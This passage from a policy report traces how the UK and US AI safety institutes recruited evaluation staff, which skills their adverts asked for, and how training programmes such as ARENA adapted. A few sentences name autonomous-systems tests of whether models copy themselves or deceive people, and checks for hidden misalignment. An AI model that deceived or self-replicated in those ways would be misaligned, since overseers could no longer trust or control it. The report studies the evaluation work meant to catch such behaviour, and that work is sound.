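The government also sets conditions when officials leave. DSIT published its decisions on six departing officials in 2025, two of whom joined Anthropic. One, a deputy director for international AI policy, had to withdraw from live policy discussions immediately and avoid dealing with the government for three months. For a year she could not lobby it for Anthropic's particular benefit. The other, a head of AI engineering, started at Anthropic the day after leaving, on condition that he did not use privileged information.

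DSIT did not identify either of them as institute staff, so their moves are not evidence of where the institute's researchers go. They do illustrate how little the rules restrict moves to AI companies. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review that recommended ways to modernise these rules for senior officials.

### Mission against pay

In October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce described persuading leading AI researchers to join the government as its hardest challenge so far. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," it wrote. Besides higher pay, the leading companies offered prestige and better opportunities to learn. The institute has since tried to compete on those too, and in 2026 it was offering recruits access to several companies' models before release, opportunities to publish, and freedom from commercial pressure.

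The argument that people will accept lower pay for the sake of the mission has held up fairly well for recruitment, since the institute built a technical team of more than 100 on salaries that companies could easily beat. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) judged that it had been effective at bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay, but the paper relied on the Commission's article about its own pilot, so it is not really an independent assessment. There is also no count of the people who turned the institute down because of the money, so it is not known how much the low pay hurt recruitment.

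A sense of mission may do more to attract people than to keep them. The New York Times reported that some of those who gave up company salaries described their time at the institute as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they saw it as temporary. A researcher may accept a large pay cut for two years but not for a whole career, especially if the contract lasts only two years.

There is no published turnover rate. If everyone stayed for two years, a team of 100 would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size, which is more than the team's actual yearly growth. The true rate may be much lower, but turnover could create as many jobs as growth does. High turnover would harm the institute but help training programmes, whose graduates could apply for the vacancies.

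The known destinations of leavers do not suggest that AI companies were simply hiring back the institute's staff. Neither Krueger nor Chowdhury left for an AI company, and Wallich went to a non-profit. Ilott, the former director, was the department's director general for emerging technology and AI by June 2026. The AI Security Institute now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist, though in June 2026 it still named him as an adviser to one of its research teams.

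Nearly all of these are prominent people whose moves attract attention. If a research engineer left for Google DeepMind after 18 months, hardly anyone outside the institute would notice. Companies could therefore have hired a fair number of the institute's junior and mid-level staff without it becoming public.

The institute's leadership has changed often. Beaumont, who followed Ilott, was an interim director. In June 2026 the department advertised for a director and asked candidates to agree to stay for at least three years, though it could not hold them to this. Leung became vice-chair that September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors.

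### Hiring in late 2026

Hiring was still a constraint in mid-2026, by the institute's own account. It wrote in an advert for a pay and reward lead that it was trying to solve "complex and novel problems around pay, retention, and workforce competitiveness". The recruit would work on the technical allowance and staff retention, and gather evidence on what other employers paid.

There is less evidence for the autumn. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight openings on its job board, but four were only invitations to express interest, including one for a research director. Of the four definite vacancies, two were for leads and one was for a senior engineer. The list may have been short because the institute had filled most of its posts, or because it lacked the budget for more. The emphasis on senior roles suggests that senior people were still the hardest to find, as they had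 been in 2023. For someone just finishing a training programme, the shortage of junior vacancies was probably a bigger problem than the pay.

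## Hiring at the US institute, 2024–2025

The US institute probably hired too few people, over too short a period, for its vacancies alone to have had much effect on AI safety training. It appointed seven leaders between February and April 2024 and then recruited a technical team, which probably had a few dozen people at most, though no official count exists. Within a year a new president had frozen federal hiring, and NIST was preparing dismissals. The first premise, that the institutes hired enough technical staff to matter, is therefore much weaker for the US than for the UK.

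### The first seven appointments

In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Kelly came from the White House, where she had helped to design President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Tabassi was a senior scientist at NIST and had led the development of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Tabassi would lead the institute's technical programmes, including evaluations of large language models, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

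The institute added five more leaders in April, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, designing and running tests of frontier models for capabilities relevant to national security. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who directed an AI division at the University of Southern California, became chief vision officer. Mara Quintero Campbell moved from another part of the Commerce Department to run operations. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, became a senior adviser responsible for relations with civil society, and Mark Latonero, a former White House AI official, took over international work.

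Four of the seven (Kelly, Tabassi, Campbell and Latonero) came from inside the federal government. Going by the department's biographies, only Christiano had experience of testing frontier models. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began, and was on the UK institute's advisory board. So the US institute filled its main evaluation job from the same small group of people that the UK institute had drawn on.

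None of these jobs was open to someone who had just finished a course or fellowship, so they could affect training only through the researchers the new leaders later hired.

### Routes into federal service

Biden's executive order told agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly, an effort the White House called the AI talent surge. One of its main tools was direct-hire authority, which the government's personnel office approved for several kinds of AI job at the end of 2023. Federal agencies normally have to score and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets them skip those steps and appoint any qualified applicant where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, though they still have to announce the vacancy.

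Direct hire speeds up recruitment but does not raise pay. Salaries on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, could not exceed $191,900 in 2024, and NIST's own pay bands have broadly the same ceiling. The UK institute's top technical salary of £145,000 is worth about the same. Some senior federal specialists can earn more. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, put the top of federal pay at around $250,000 and described this as a fraction of what companies offer even median AI talent.

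An agency can also hire someone for a fixed term, usually of more than one year and up to four. This suits a researcher who wants to spend a few years in government, but the job comes with normal federal pay and no right to a permanent position afterwards.

The third route is to borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university, a state or local government or an eligible non-profit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The employee can stay on the home payroll while the agency repays some or all of the cost, so a well-paid professor need not take a pay cut. AI companies cannot lend staff under the act. Reich's "public service leave" from Stanford looks like such a loan, although the department did not name the legal arrangement. NIST also takes guest researchers, whose salaries usually come from another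 institution or a grant.

| Route | Pay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Federal scale, up to $191,900 for most posts in 2024 | Permanent or fixed-term |
| Fixed-term appointment | Federal scale | Ordinarily up to four years |
| Loan from a university or non-profit | Can stay at the home employer's rate | Two years, extendable to four |
| Guest researcher | Usually no federal salary | Set by agreement |

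Citizenship was probably a bigger obstacle than pay for many people leaving training programmes. US federal agencies can generally give permanent and fixed-term civil service jobs only to US citizens and nationals, whereas the UK institute accepts most nationalities for technical posts. A Berkeley fellowship with participants from a dozen countries could therefore prepare only some of them for a job at NIST.

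### The dispute over Christiano

In March 2024, a month before the official announcement, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that the institute would be less objective because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future should take priority. Critics of effective altruism argue that its focus on AI wiping out humanity takes attention away from harms that people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation.

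One source also alleged that NIST had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling staff, and the appointment reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

The report relied on at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the matter. It did not include the number of people who had threatened to leave, and Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not responded when it was published. Two sources are enough to show that some staff objected, but not that there was a "crisis" in an agency of about 3,400 people. Members of both parties on the House science committee had already raised a related worry on the record in December 2023, when they wrote to NIST about a planned research partnership with RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. They complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had received too little criticism from outside experts.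 Their letter was about research grants, not Christiano.

Christiano's supporters pointed to his expertise. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Biden's order required work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also thought the order's tight deadlines made fast hiring necessary. When the appointment became official, Axios quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, calling him "precisely the caliber of expert we need". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the appointment as a sign that the department would handle AI risks in a neutral and balanced way.

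Kaushik also had some sympathy for the objectors. NIST was used to carefully measuring things that exist, and testing general-purpose models for hypothetical dangers was "uncharted territory". He said he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made NIST's best scientists leave.

The case for Christiano's expertise is strong, because hardly anyone else in early 2024 had organised independent tests of unreleased frontier models. His expertise doesn't fully answer the objection, since an expert's beliefs can still influence which dangers he tests for. But the order had already made national security risks a priority, which limited his choice. The dispute showed people training in AI safety that links to the movement could make them controversial in Washington, though such links had been no obvious handicap at the UK institute.

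### Ten million dollars

When Raimondo named the first two leaders, the institute had no money of its own. Rumman Chowdhury, whose brief role at the UK institute had just ended, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that it was an "unfunded mandate". A bipartisan group of senators had asked for $10 million in January. In March, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to that amount to set up the institute.

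In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public conversation with Kelly at the Washington think tank CSIS, the interviewer said the UK institute had about £50 million a year, or $65 million. On those figures, the US institute had about 15% as much. In April 2024, Axios reported that NIST was also asking Congress for $65 million, but that request was meant to cover key parts of the executive order, not only the institute.

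Assuming $250,000 a person for salary, benefits and overheads, the institute could have employed 40 people if it had spent the whole $10 million on staff. But it also needed computing power, outside contractors and administrators, and if those took half the money, it could have filled only 20 other posts. Borrowing staff who were still paid by their home employers, or getting help from elsewhere in NIST, could have made the team larger, but not as large as the British one.

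A consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations gave the institute some help through joint task forces on topics such as biosecurity and safeguards. This gave the institute access to expertise it could not afford to employ, but it created few government jobs.

### The technical team

In the July 2024 interview, Kelly said that the institute was recruiting top researchers from MIT and Stanford, who worked alongside NIST scientists, and that it had "teams of experts" from many of the leading safety labs. She gave no headcount, and did not name the labs or say whether the recruits were professors, recent graduates or people who had come through a fellowship. The institute had not yet begun testing models before their release, but Kelly expected it to start within months.

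The US institute did build a working team. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test that it ran with its UK counterpart while both were still called AI Safety Institutes. But the test is poor evidence of the US team's size, because the British team may have done much of the work. Kelly acknowledged that her institute was using Inspect and evaluations the UK had built.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, put the UK institute's staff at more than three times the US institute's. The UK institute reported about 200 staff that summer, which implies a rough upper limit of 67 in the US. If the article was comparing the US total with only the roughly 100 technical staff in the UK, the US figure would be below about 33, which fits the budget better. Neither figure can be applied directly to 2024, when the US institute was only starting to hire.

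Frontier AI evaluation is such a small field that a team of 30 could still be a significant employer, as the UK institute's team was in May 2024. But the UK team then kept growing for two years. If the US institute filled 20 or 30 posts once and then only replaced people who left, it would have offered perhaps five to ten jobs a year, some of them for senior staff and most of them open only to US citizens. A training programme would have had little reason to redesign its course for so few openings.

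### January to March 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. He also froze most civilian federal hiring and later extended the freeze until mid-October. Revoking the order removed the presidential instructions behind the institute's work and the talent surge, but it did not close the institute.

Congress had not passed a law authorising the institute. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes an October 2024 letter in which companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI urged Congress to do so before the end of the year. Congress did not, which left the new administration free to reorganise the institute.

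Kelly left in early February 2025, and the institute's staff did not attend that month's international AI summit in Paris. About a week after the summit, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff in offices that handled subsidies and research under the CHIPS Act, a law to expand American semiconductor manufacturing. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted" because all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs.

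Probation is the trial period at the start of a federal job, usually one year but two in some posts. During it, an agency can dismiss someone much more easily than an established employee, who must be given notice and a chance to reply formally, and who can usually appeal. Probationary employees are therefore the easiest to remove when an administration wants to cut staff quickly, regardless of how valuable their work is.

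This puts a new team at far greater risk of losing people than an old one, even if their work is equally good. The 497 people were roughly one in seven of NIST's staff. The institute had begun recruiting only in February 2024, so nearly every researcher it hired from outside government would still have been in their first year. Tabassi, with her long career at NIST, would probably have been safe.

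A year earlier, Chowdhury had welcomed the institute's placement inside NIST because its employees were civil servants and so "not at the whims of whoever is in power". Established staff broadly had that protection, but people who had arrived the previous summer largely did not.

Far fewer people were dismissed than planned. In early March, Axios reported that NIST had let 73 probationary employees go that week, about 15% of the expected number. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and none of the 73 were technical staff. If that is correct, the institute's researchers kept their jobs in this round, and "gutted" was the wrong word for what happened to them. The institute may still have lost administrators, or researchers who resigned because they expected to be dismissed next. Axios pointed out that dismissed science and technology staff could easily find private-sector jobs and might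 not return even if the government asked them to.

The threat may have mattered to applicants nearly as much as the dismissals. Someone choosing between job offers in February 2025 would have read that the institute's staff were about to be fired, and no new vacancies followed the March news because of the hiring freeze.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. In *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. A NIST presentation (2026) listed the centre's priorities, including spreading the use of American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American systems from adversaries. The centre kept evaluating models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so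 it still needed people who could run tests. Its new aims may have attracted more security specialists and fewer people whose main concern was losing control of AI.

The centre was publicly looking for staff again by the end of 2025. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered federal jobs, guest researcher posts and other ways to take part. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* dated the appeal to 19 December and linked it to 17 tasks given to the centre under Trump's AI Action Plan. The appeal was only a call for interest, much like the UK institute's 2023 form, and gave no recruitment target.

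The centre remained short of money. Its $10 million budget, spread over 17 tasks, came to less than $600,000 each. Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to put the centre into law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The think tank IFP estimated that the centre's work in 2026 would cost up to $84 million, of which only $3.5 million was for bringing frontier AI experts into government. Most of the rest was for evaluations, standards, monitoring, computing and other staff.

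By November 2026 the US institute's budget was still $10 million a year. That was about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, and closer to one-sixth according to Transformer. On Transformer's figures, the UK institute had a much larger team and roughly twice as much money per employee.

The centre also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced him before he had finished joining. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a department official said only that it had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relayed a different explanation from the Washington Post, that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked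 for Anthropic.

If the Post was right, the episode matters for recruitment beyond the loss of one director. In 2024 a past job at OpenAI was one of Christiano's main qualifications. People with experience of frontier models have often gained it at one of a few companies, so even an unwritten rule against hiring former Anthropic staff would exclude some of the best candidates. A junior researcher might also hesitate to join Anthropic if it could rule out government work later.

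Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a science administrator. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

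The centre's second renaming, in October 2026, is weaker evidence about its work than the first, because it followed an executive order to replace the term "AI" across the government. Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that NASA was making the same change. The planned transfer of three senior officials to the White House could affect staffing more, since three people would be a tenth of a team of 30. A White House official, quoted in a report relayed by Reuters, blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. An Associated Press report published by ABC News included an argument that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, as well as critics' fears of political pressure on its findings.

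## Which skills the institutes asked for

The UK institute described the skills it wanted in increasing detail between 2023 and 2025. The second premise is that the institutes specified those skills in enough detail for a teacher to act on. This holds fairly well for the UK from about mid-2024, when outsiders could read its job adverts alongside its free software, but less well for 2023. Almost all the evidence is British, because the US institute hired far fewer people.

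### Three adverts compared

The expression-of-interest form of summer 2023 gave only a few examples of useful experience, such as evaluating language models or fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen examples). More detailed job descriptions followed that autumn. The AI Safety Institute's *Senior Research Engineer* job description has the same wording as a LinkedIn advert that Computer Weekly quoted in October 2023 in *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*.

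The table compares it with two later adverts for research scientists. The AI Safety Institute accepted applications for the first until August 2024. The AI Security Institute published the second in May 2025, for a team that tries to get the best possible performance from a model so that the institute does not underestimate what the model can do.

| | Senior research engineer, 2023 | Research scientist, 2024 | Research scientist, 2025 |
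|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Build research software; run and improve existing evaluations; analyse results | Set directions for evaluations; lead projects testing capabilities and safeguards | Build tools for AI agents; fine-tune models; study how agents behave |
| Experience | At least four years in a similar role | Some of: PhD or equivalent research, work with language models | Some of: machine-learning research, machine-learning engineering, independent work |
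| Selection criteria | Knowledge of training, adapting, deploying "and/or evaluating" models; software projects; research in a mixed team | Some of: strong Python, basic machine learning, statistics, interest in policy questions | 14 listed criteria, including Python, choice of research problems, and knowledge of evaluations and of safety research |

In a 2023 job advert, the institute listed evaluating models as one of six kinds of knowledge joined by "and/or", so an engineer who had only trained or deployed models could qualify. In 2024, the skills it hoped to find in a research scientist included statistics and work with language models but not experience of evaluations, and it did not expect candidates to have them all. By May 2025, it assessed "model evaluations knowledge" and "AI safety research knowledge" as separate criteria.

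Part of this change may come from the hiring rules. The 2025 advert lists every selection criterion because the Civil Service Commission requires it, whereas the 2024 post was exempt from open competition. The institute may have been judging candidates on their knowledge of evaluations all along without listing it as a criterion. Either way, outsiders could prepare only for the published criteria.

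The comparison is rough, partly because the three jobs differ. The AI Safety Institute's *Research Engineer* advert, probably from 2024, is a closer match for the 2023 advert and repeats most of its text. The institute dropped "senior" from the title and asked for "substantial experience" instead of four years. It also raised the minimum stay from six months to twelve and asked applicants to choose an area of work. People with less than four years' experience could now apply, but the skills required were almost identical.

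Of the 14 criteria in 2025, eight are technical or scientific. The other six are written communication, verbal communication, teamwork, interpersonal skills, tackling challenging problems and learning through coaching. A short course can teach Python and the basics of evaluation, but choosing a good research problem usually takes longer to learn. The list does not state the level required for each skill, so a candidate could not tell whether "frontier model training knowledge" meant having read a few papers or having trained a large model.

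The application form for the 2024 job gave candidates 500 words to answer several questions, including what technical projects the UK government most needed to undertake in the next few months to advance AI safety. The first test was a coding exercise, which candidates had to finish within 72 hours.

### Four kinds of job

Evaluation talent means people who can design, build, run and interpret evaluations of frontier AI. The adverts divide this work mainly between research scientists, who decide what to test, design the experiments and interpret the results, and research engineers, who build and maintain the software for those experiments. But the institute also expected engineers to help plan research, and in 2025 it looked for people willing to alternate between the two roles.

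In 2023 the institute also wanted engineers to judge when software had to be robust enough to support several experiments and when "good enough" code would do to test an idea quickly. This judgement is hard to teach from a textbook, and a bootcamp project that nobody uses afterwards gives little practice in it.

Subject experts bring knowledge of a particular danger or of the people affected. A typical task in the AI Safety Institute's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* role for biology and chemistry was designing a test for protein design tools. The institute's *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research* would run experiments on how AI affects its users, such as whether talking to a model makes them more anxious or more likely to believe fake news. A programme that teaches only coding would not prepare anyone for this second job, because the institute required significant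 experience of leading experiments with human data, from either graduate study or extensive work in industry, and an understanding of research ethics and data protection.

Policy specialists use evaluation results but do not produce them. The institute (AISI) advertised for an engagement officer who would turn technical findings into briefings, slides and demonstrations for policymakers, and help departments understand how advanced AI would affect their work. The officer must understand an evaluation well enough to explain it, but does not count as evaluation talent.

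### Two hard cases

A good software engineer with no record of AI research could get a technical job at the institute, but only if they had worked with machine learning. The essential criteria in a later advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer*, included practical experience with machine-learning software such as PyTorch and with running experiments at scale. Research experience in AI safety, evaluation or interpretability was only desirable. An engineer who had spent three years training recommendation models for an online shop could have qualified.

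In January 2024 the UK institute was also recruiting a frontend developer and an engineer to design user interfaces, according to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*. People in these roles build the screens and servers that evaluators use. They count as evaluation talent only once they work on the tests themselves, as some probably do. The institute's count of technical staff may include them and so somewhat overstate the number of evaluators.

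In 2024 the AI Safety Institute was recruiting senior research scientists for foundational safety research, and one of the four areas was explaining model behaviour. It wanted a strong research record and experience with language models, but did not require applicants to have built an evaluation. A researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could therefore be eligible without experience in building evaluations.

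By June 2026, interpretability and evaluation had moved closer together as specialisms. The AI Security Institute was hiring for a team that used interpretability to look for misalignment that ordinary tests might miss, meaning goals or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Someone who designs such a check and interprets its results is doing evaluation, even if they have never written a list of test questions and answers.

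A fellow who studied interpretability on a training programme and then joined the institute got a government job without learning to build evaluations. Their appointment is therefore not evidence that the programme had shifted towards teaching evaluations.

### Areas of work as job families

In February 2024 Hogarth described four areas of testing. Misuse covers a model's help with cyber-attacks or chemical and biological weapons. Autonomous systems covers a model's ability to act on its own, including copying itself, deceiving people and building more powerful models. Safeguards covers how well a model's protections withstand attack. Societal impacts covers a model's effects on individuals and society.

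The January 2024 vacancies already included jobs in these areas, with posts for team leaders in cyber misuse, loss of control and safeguards. By that June, the AI Safety Institute's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2024) listed separate teams for cyber and chemical-biological misuse, bringing the number of research areas to five, and a new platform team for shared software. Applicants with no team preference could apply through this general advert, while others could look for posts with a specific team. By January 2025, the cyber team was advertising for its own engineer in the AI Safety Institute's *Research Engineer* (2025).

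The institute did not expect applicants to know both machine learning and one of these subjects, because it thought few people would. A biologist with basic coding skills could apply, as could a machine-learning researcher who knew no biology.

Autonomous systems was probably the easiest research area for someone from an AI safety course to enter, because its tests are long computer tasks and no established profession specialises in them. Newcomers to cyber misuse or chemical and biological risks had to compete with trained security researchers and scientists. Safeguards fell in between, because it required both machine learning and security skills, but being good at getting round a model's protections was an advantage. In societal impacts, a social science background was a clear advantage, at least for jobs that involved experiments on people.

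A doctorate was useful but rarely compulsory. For the 2024 research scientist post, the institute listed a PhD "or equivalent research experience" first among its criteria, but candidates needed to meet only some of them. In its general advert of June 2024, it gave a PhD only as an example of research experience that would be nice to have, and it did not ask for one in the engineering adverts. Engineering was therefore the most realistic route for someone without a long research record, especially where the institute was recruiting at junior level. It did so for software engineers in the AI Safety Institute's *Senior Software Engineer* (2024), despite the job title.

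Security clearance ruled out fewer people than one might expect. The 2024 research scientist advert covered all five research areas and specified only the basic checks that every recruit undergoes, although individual posts could require more. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires at least ten years of UK residence, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, which would exclude a 25-year-old who came to Britain for university. The institute's *Strategic Awareness* limited the job to candidates who could meet that standard, but presented it as an exception.

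### Practising on the employer's own tool

An Inspect evaluation is a short Python program that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The AI Security Institute's introductory example tests whether a model can keep track of what the people in a story know. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. The target answer is the pantry, since she put it there, but if the question were about Noah, it would be the bucket.

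The solver in this example tells the model to reason step by step, gets an answer, asks for a critique of it and then has the model write a new answer. Another model call grades the new answer, so each question takes four calls.

Applicants can learn from the criteria in a job advert that they need to know about evaluations, but not whether they know enough. With Inspect, they can practise running a test, reading the log and finding out why it failed.

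Newcomers can also produce work that an employer can inspect. In November 2024 the institute released dozens of ready-made evaluations in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cyber security, and invited outsiders to add more. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* reports that more than a dozen people had already done so. A newcomer whose evaluation was accepted had public code to show, which is probably better evidence of skill than a course certificate.

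For its June 2026 interpretability post, the institute asked research scientists for experience writing research code, and gave PyTorch and Inspect as examples of suitable software. It also listed prior training in technical AI safety, "such as through the MATS program", as a useful signal. This was a very direct message to training programmes, but it came after the period in which they are supposed to have changed.

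Inspect makes it easy to build and run a test, but using it doesn't necessarily teach people what is worth testing. *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024), a blog post by a student on BlueDot's alignment course, describes trying Inspect in December 2024. The student found the software easy to set up, but reached a limit on calls to GPT-4 after 100 questions, having not realised how many calls the example made. After running it, the student felt more comfortable with Inspect but less confident about what a good evaluation would look like.

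Inspect is also useful for jobs outside the British government. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that other government institutions have adopted it, and that Apollo Research dropped its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR built its evaluation platform on it. Inspect is therefore a safer choice for teachers, since graduates can use it with several employers. Its use elsewhere also makes it harder to argue that a course teaching Inspect was responding to the UK institute's vacancies in particular.

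### The bounty

On 5 November 2024, the AI Security Institute launched a bounty for new tests of autonomous systems and for agent scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and helps it recover from errors. It moved the deadline from 30 November to 14 December because interest was higher than expected. Two days before the deadline, one blogger was learning Inspect to enter.

The competition had two stages. In the first, entrants submitted only an evaluation design or a scaffold proposal. The student discovered this after spending time on the software, and concluded that the entry needed a good idea. Entrants who advanced with an evaluation design received £2,000 for computing costs and had until 15 March 2025 at the latest to build the evaluation.

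The institute expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful evaluation, at £100 to £200 per hour of development, which implies between 15 and 150 hours of work. The starting salary for a Level 4 researcher, £85,000, comes to about £44 an hour over a 37-hour week, so the bounty paid well for a successful entry. But an entrant could spend weeks on a test and receive nothing beyond the computing award.

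*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, set detailed requirements for the finished evaluation. It had to run in Inspect, score answers automatically and include tests for any custom tools or scorers. Entrants also had to supply a log proving that a person or a leading model could complete at least one example, to guard against a model failing only because the task was impossible. They then had to run the whole evaluation on a leading model and check the logs by hand for technical faults.

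Some of the most useful advice from Black and colleagues was optional. They recommended asking an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it much easier than it looks to an outsider. They also wanted tests hard enough that models would not master them within one to two years, and discouraged having a model rate answers numerically, because such ratings can be inaccurate or biased.

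These documents were much more useful to a teacher than a job advert. They explained what a professional evaluation must contain and why, and the bounty announcement came with a reading list that included Apollo's starter guide and research by METR and Google DeepMind. The institute also held two question-and-answer sessions and posted the recordings. Anyone planning a course that winter could have used this material as a syllabus outline, though much of the recommended reading came from other organisations and a teacher could have found it without the institute's help.

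The numbers of entrants and winners are not known. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's dated list of blog posts, includes the results of two grant programmes but no announcement of bounty winners up to late October 2026. The bounty may still have succeeded, because the institute planned to add accepted evaluations to a private collection, where models could not learn the answers, so successful work might never have become public. Without results, the bounty is evidence of what the institute wanted and of some interest from outsiders, but not of how many people had the skills to provide it.

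### Grants and the engineering playbook

The research grants were a weaker guide for anyone deciding what to learn. In October 2024 the institute offered up to £200,000 per project for work on systemic safety, the study of risks that arise when people use AI across society. Evaluations were only a small part of that subject, and the money was for UK research organisations and their partners, so a newcomer could benefit only by joining one. The institute announced 20 awards in April 2025. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Grants on this scale probably created research jobs, but many of those jobs would have needed skills other than building tests.

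The engineering playbook, published in June 2026, is much closer to a training manual, but it came too late to have caused any change in courses before 2026. It divides the work into five layers: Evaluate (the tests themselves), Isolate (running untrusted code safely), Connect (managing access to AI companies' models and its cost), Run (providing researchers with machines and data), and Scale (supplying enough computing power for the largest open models).

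The institute wrote it for anyone from a researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation building its own testing platform. Inspect mainly covers the first layer and part of the second. A graduate who had learned only Inspect could have built a test in 2024 or 2025, but would have had to learn much of the surrounding engineering on the job.

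## What training programmes changed

At least four programmes moved towards evaluation work in 2024 and 2025, but most of the changes were small. The third premise, that programmes changed what they taught or whom they admitted, therefore holds. ARENA, the London bootcamp, added a week on evaluations. MATS and LASR Labs, which both place newcomers under experienced researchers, brought in mentors from the UK institute. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, had volunteers build tests in the institute's software. None of the four gave government vacancies as its reason.

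### Four kinds of change

A programme adds content when it teaches something earlier participants did not learn. It adds mentors when an employer's staff start supervising participants, which can change what people work on even if the syllabus stays the same. Some programmes take on new projects for the employer, so that participants produce work it uses. A programme can also relabel existing work, for instance by calling a study of how models deceive people an "evaluation".

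Relabelling does not support the third premise, because participants learn the same things as before. New content is usually the strongest evidence, because it reaches everyone on the course, whereas a new mentor may reach only three or four people.

### A new week at ARENA

ARENA made the clearest change in content by adding a week on evaluations. Its early 2024 course had 11 participants and no such week. The next course, from 2 September to 4 October 2024, had 33 participants and covered evaluations in the week of 16 September, according to the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* by Li, Hindmarch and Fox (2024). The other weeks covered neural networks (optional), interpretability, reinforcement learning and a final project.

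The evaluations week begins with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause harm and what abilities it would need. Participants also use a language model to generate test questions in bulk, learn Inspect, and build agents, which are models that use tools to work through multi-step tasks. By the end they should be able to test for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model's goals differ from what its developers intended. The week covers much of what the UK institute wanted in 2024, but the listed topics do not include statistics, which the institute hoped its research scientists would know.

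Participants rated their confidence in designing evaluations at 6.0 out of 7, higher than their average for interpretability (5.6) or reinforcement learning (5.4). But they thought they could have learned the evaluations material alone in 1.6 weeks, compared with 3.7 for interpretability and 3.2 for reinforcement learning, so the evaluations week may have been easier. Only 12 of the 33 participants filled in a separate feedback form, rating the week 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. Their most common complaint was bugs in the code. These are all self-ratings, and nobody tested whether participants could build a sound evaluation.

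The organisers planned to spend less time on writing prompts by hand and more on agents and the software that runs tests. That would have brought the week closer to the daily work of the institute's engineers.

ARENA selected 33 participants from about 350 applicants. Ten of the 33 had worked as software engineers at top companies for more than four years, so they may already have met the experience requirement in the UK institute's 2023 advert for senior engineers. They probably lacked knowledge of evaluations and AI safety, which a short course can teach.

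Li and colleagues gave two reasons for the new week. Evaluations had "become a crucial field of AI safety", and they knew of no high-quality teaching materials on safety evaluations. Neither reason was about vacancies. However, one of ARENA's four measures of success is how much it speeds up participants' moves into AI safety jobs, so its organisers had a motive to teach what employers wanted. They also very likely knew who was hiring, because they ran the course in an office shared with several AI safety organisations, where one participant valued meeting people from the UK institute and Apollo Research.

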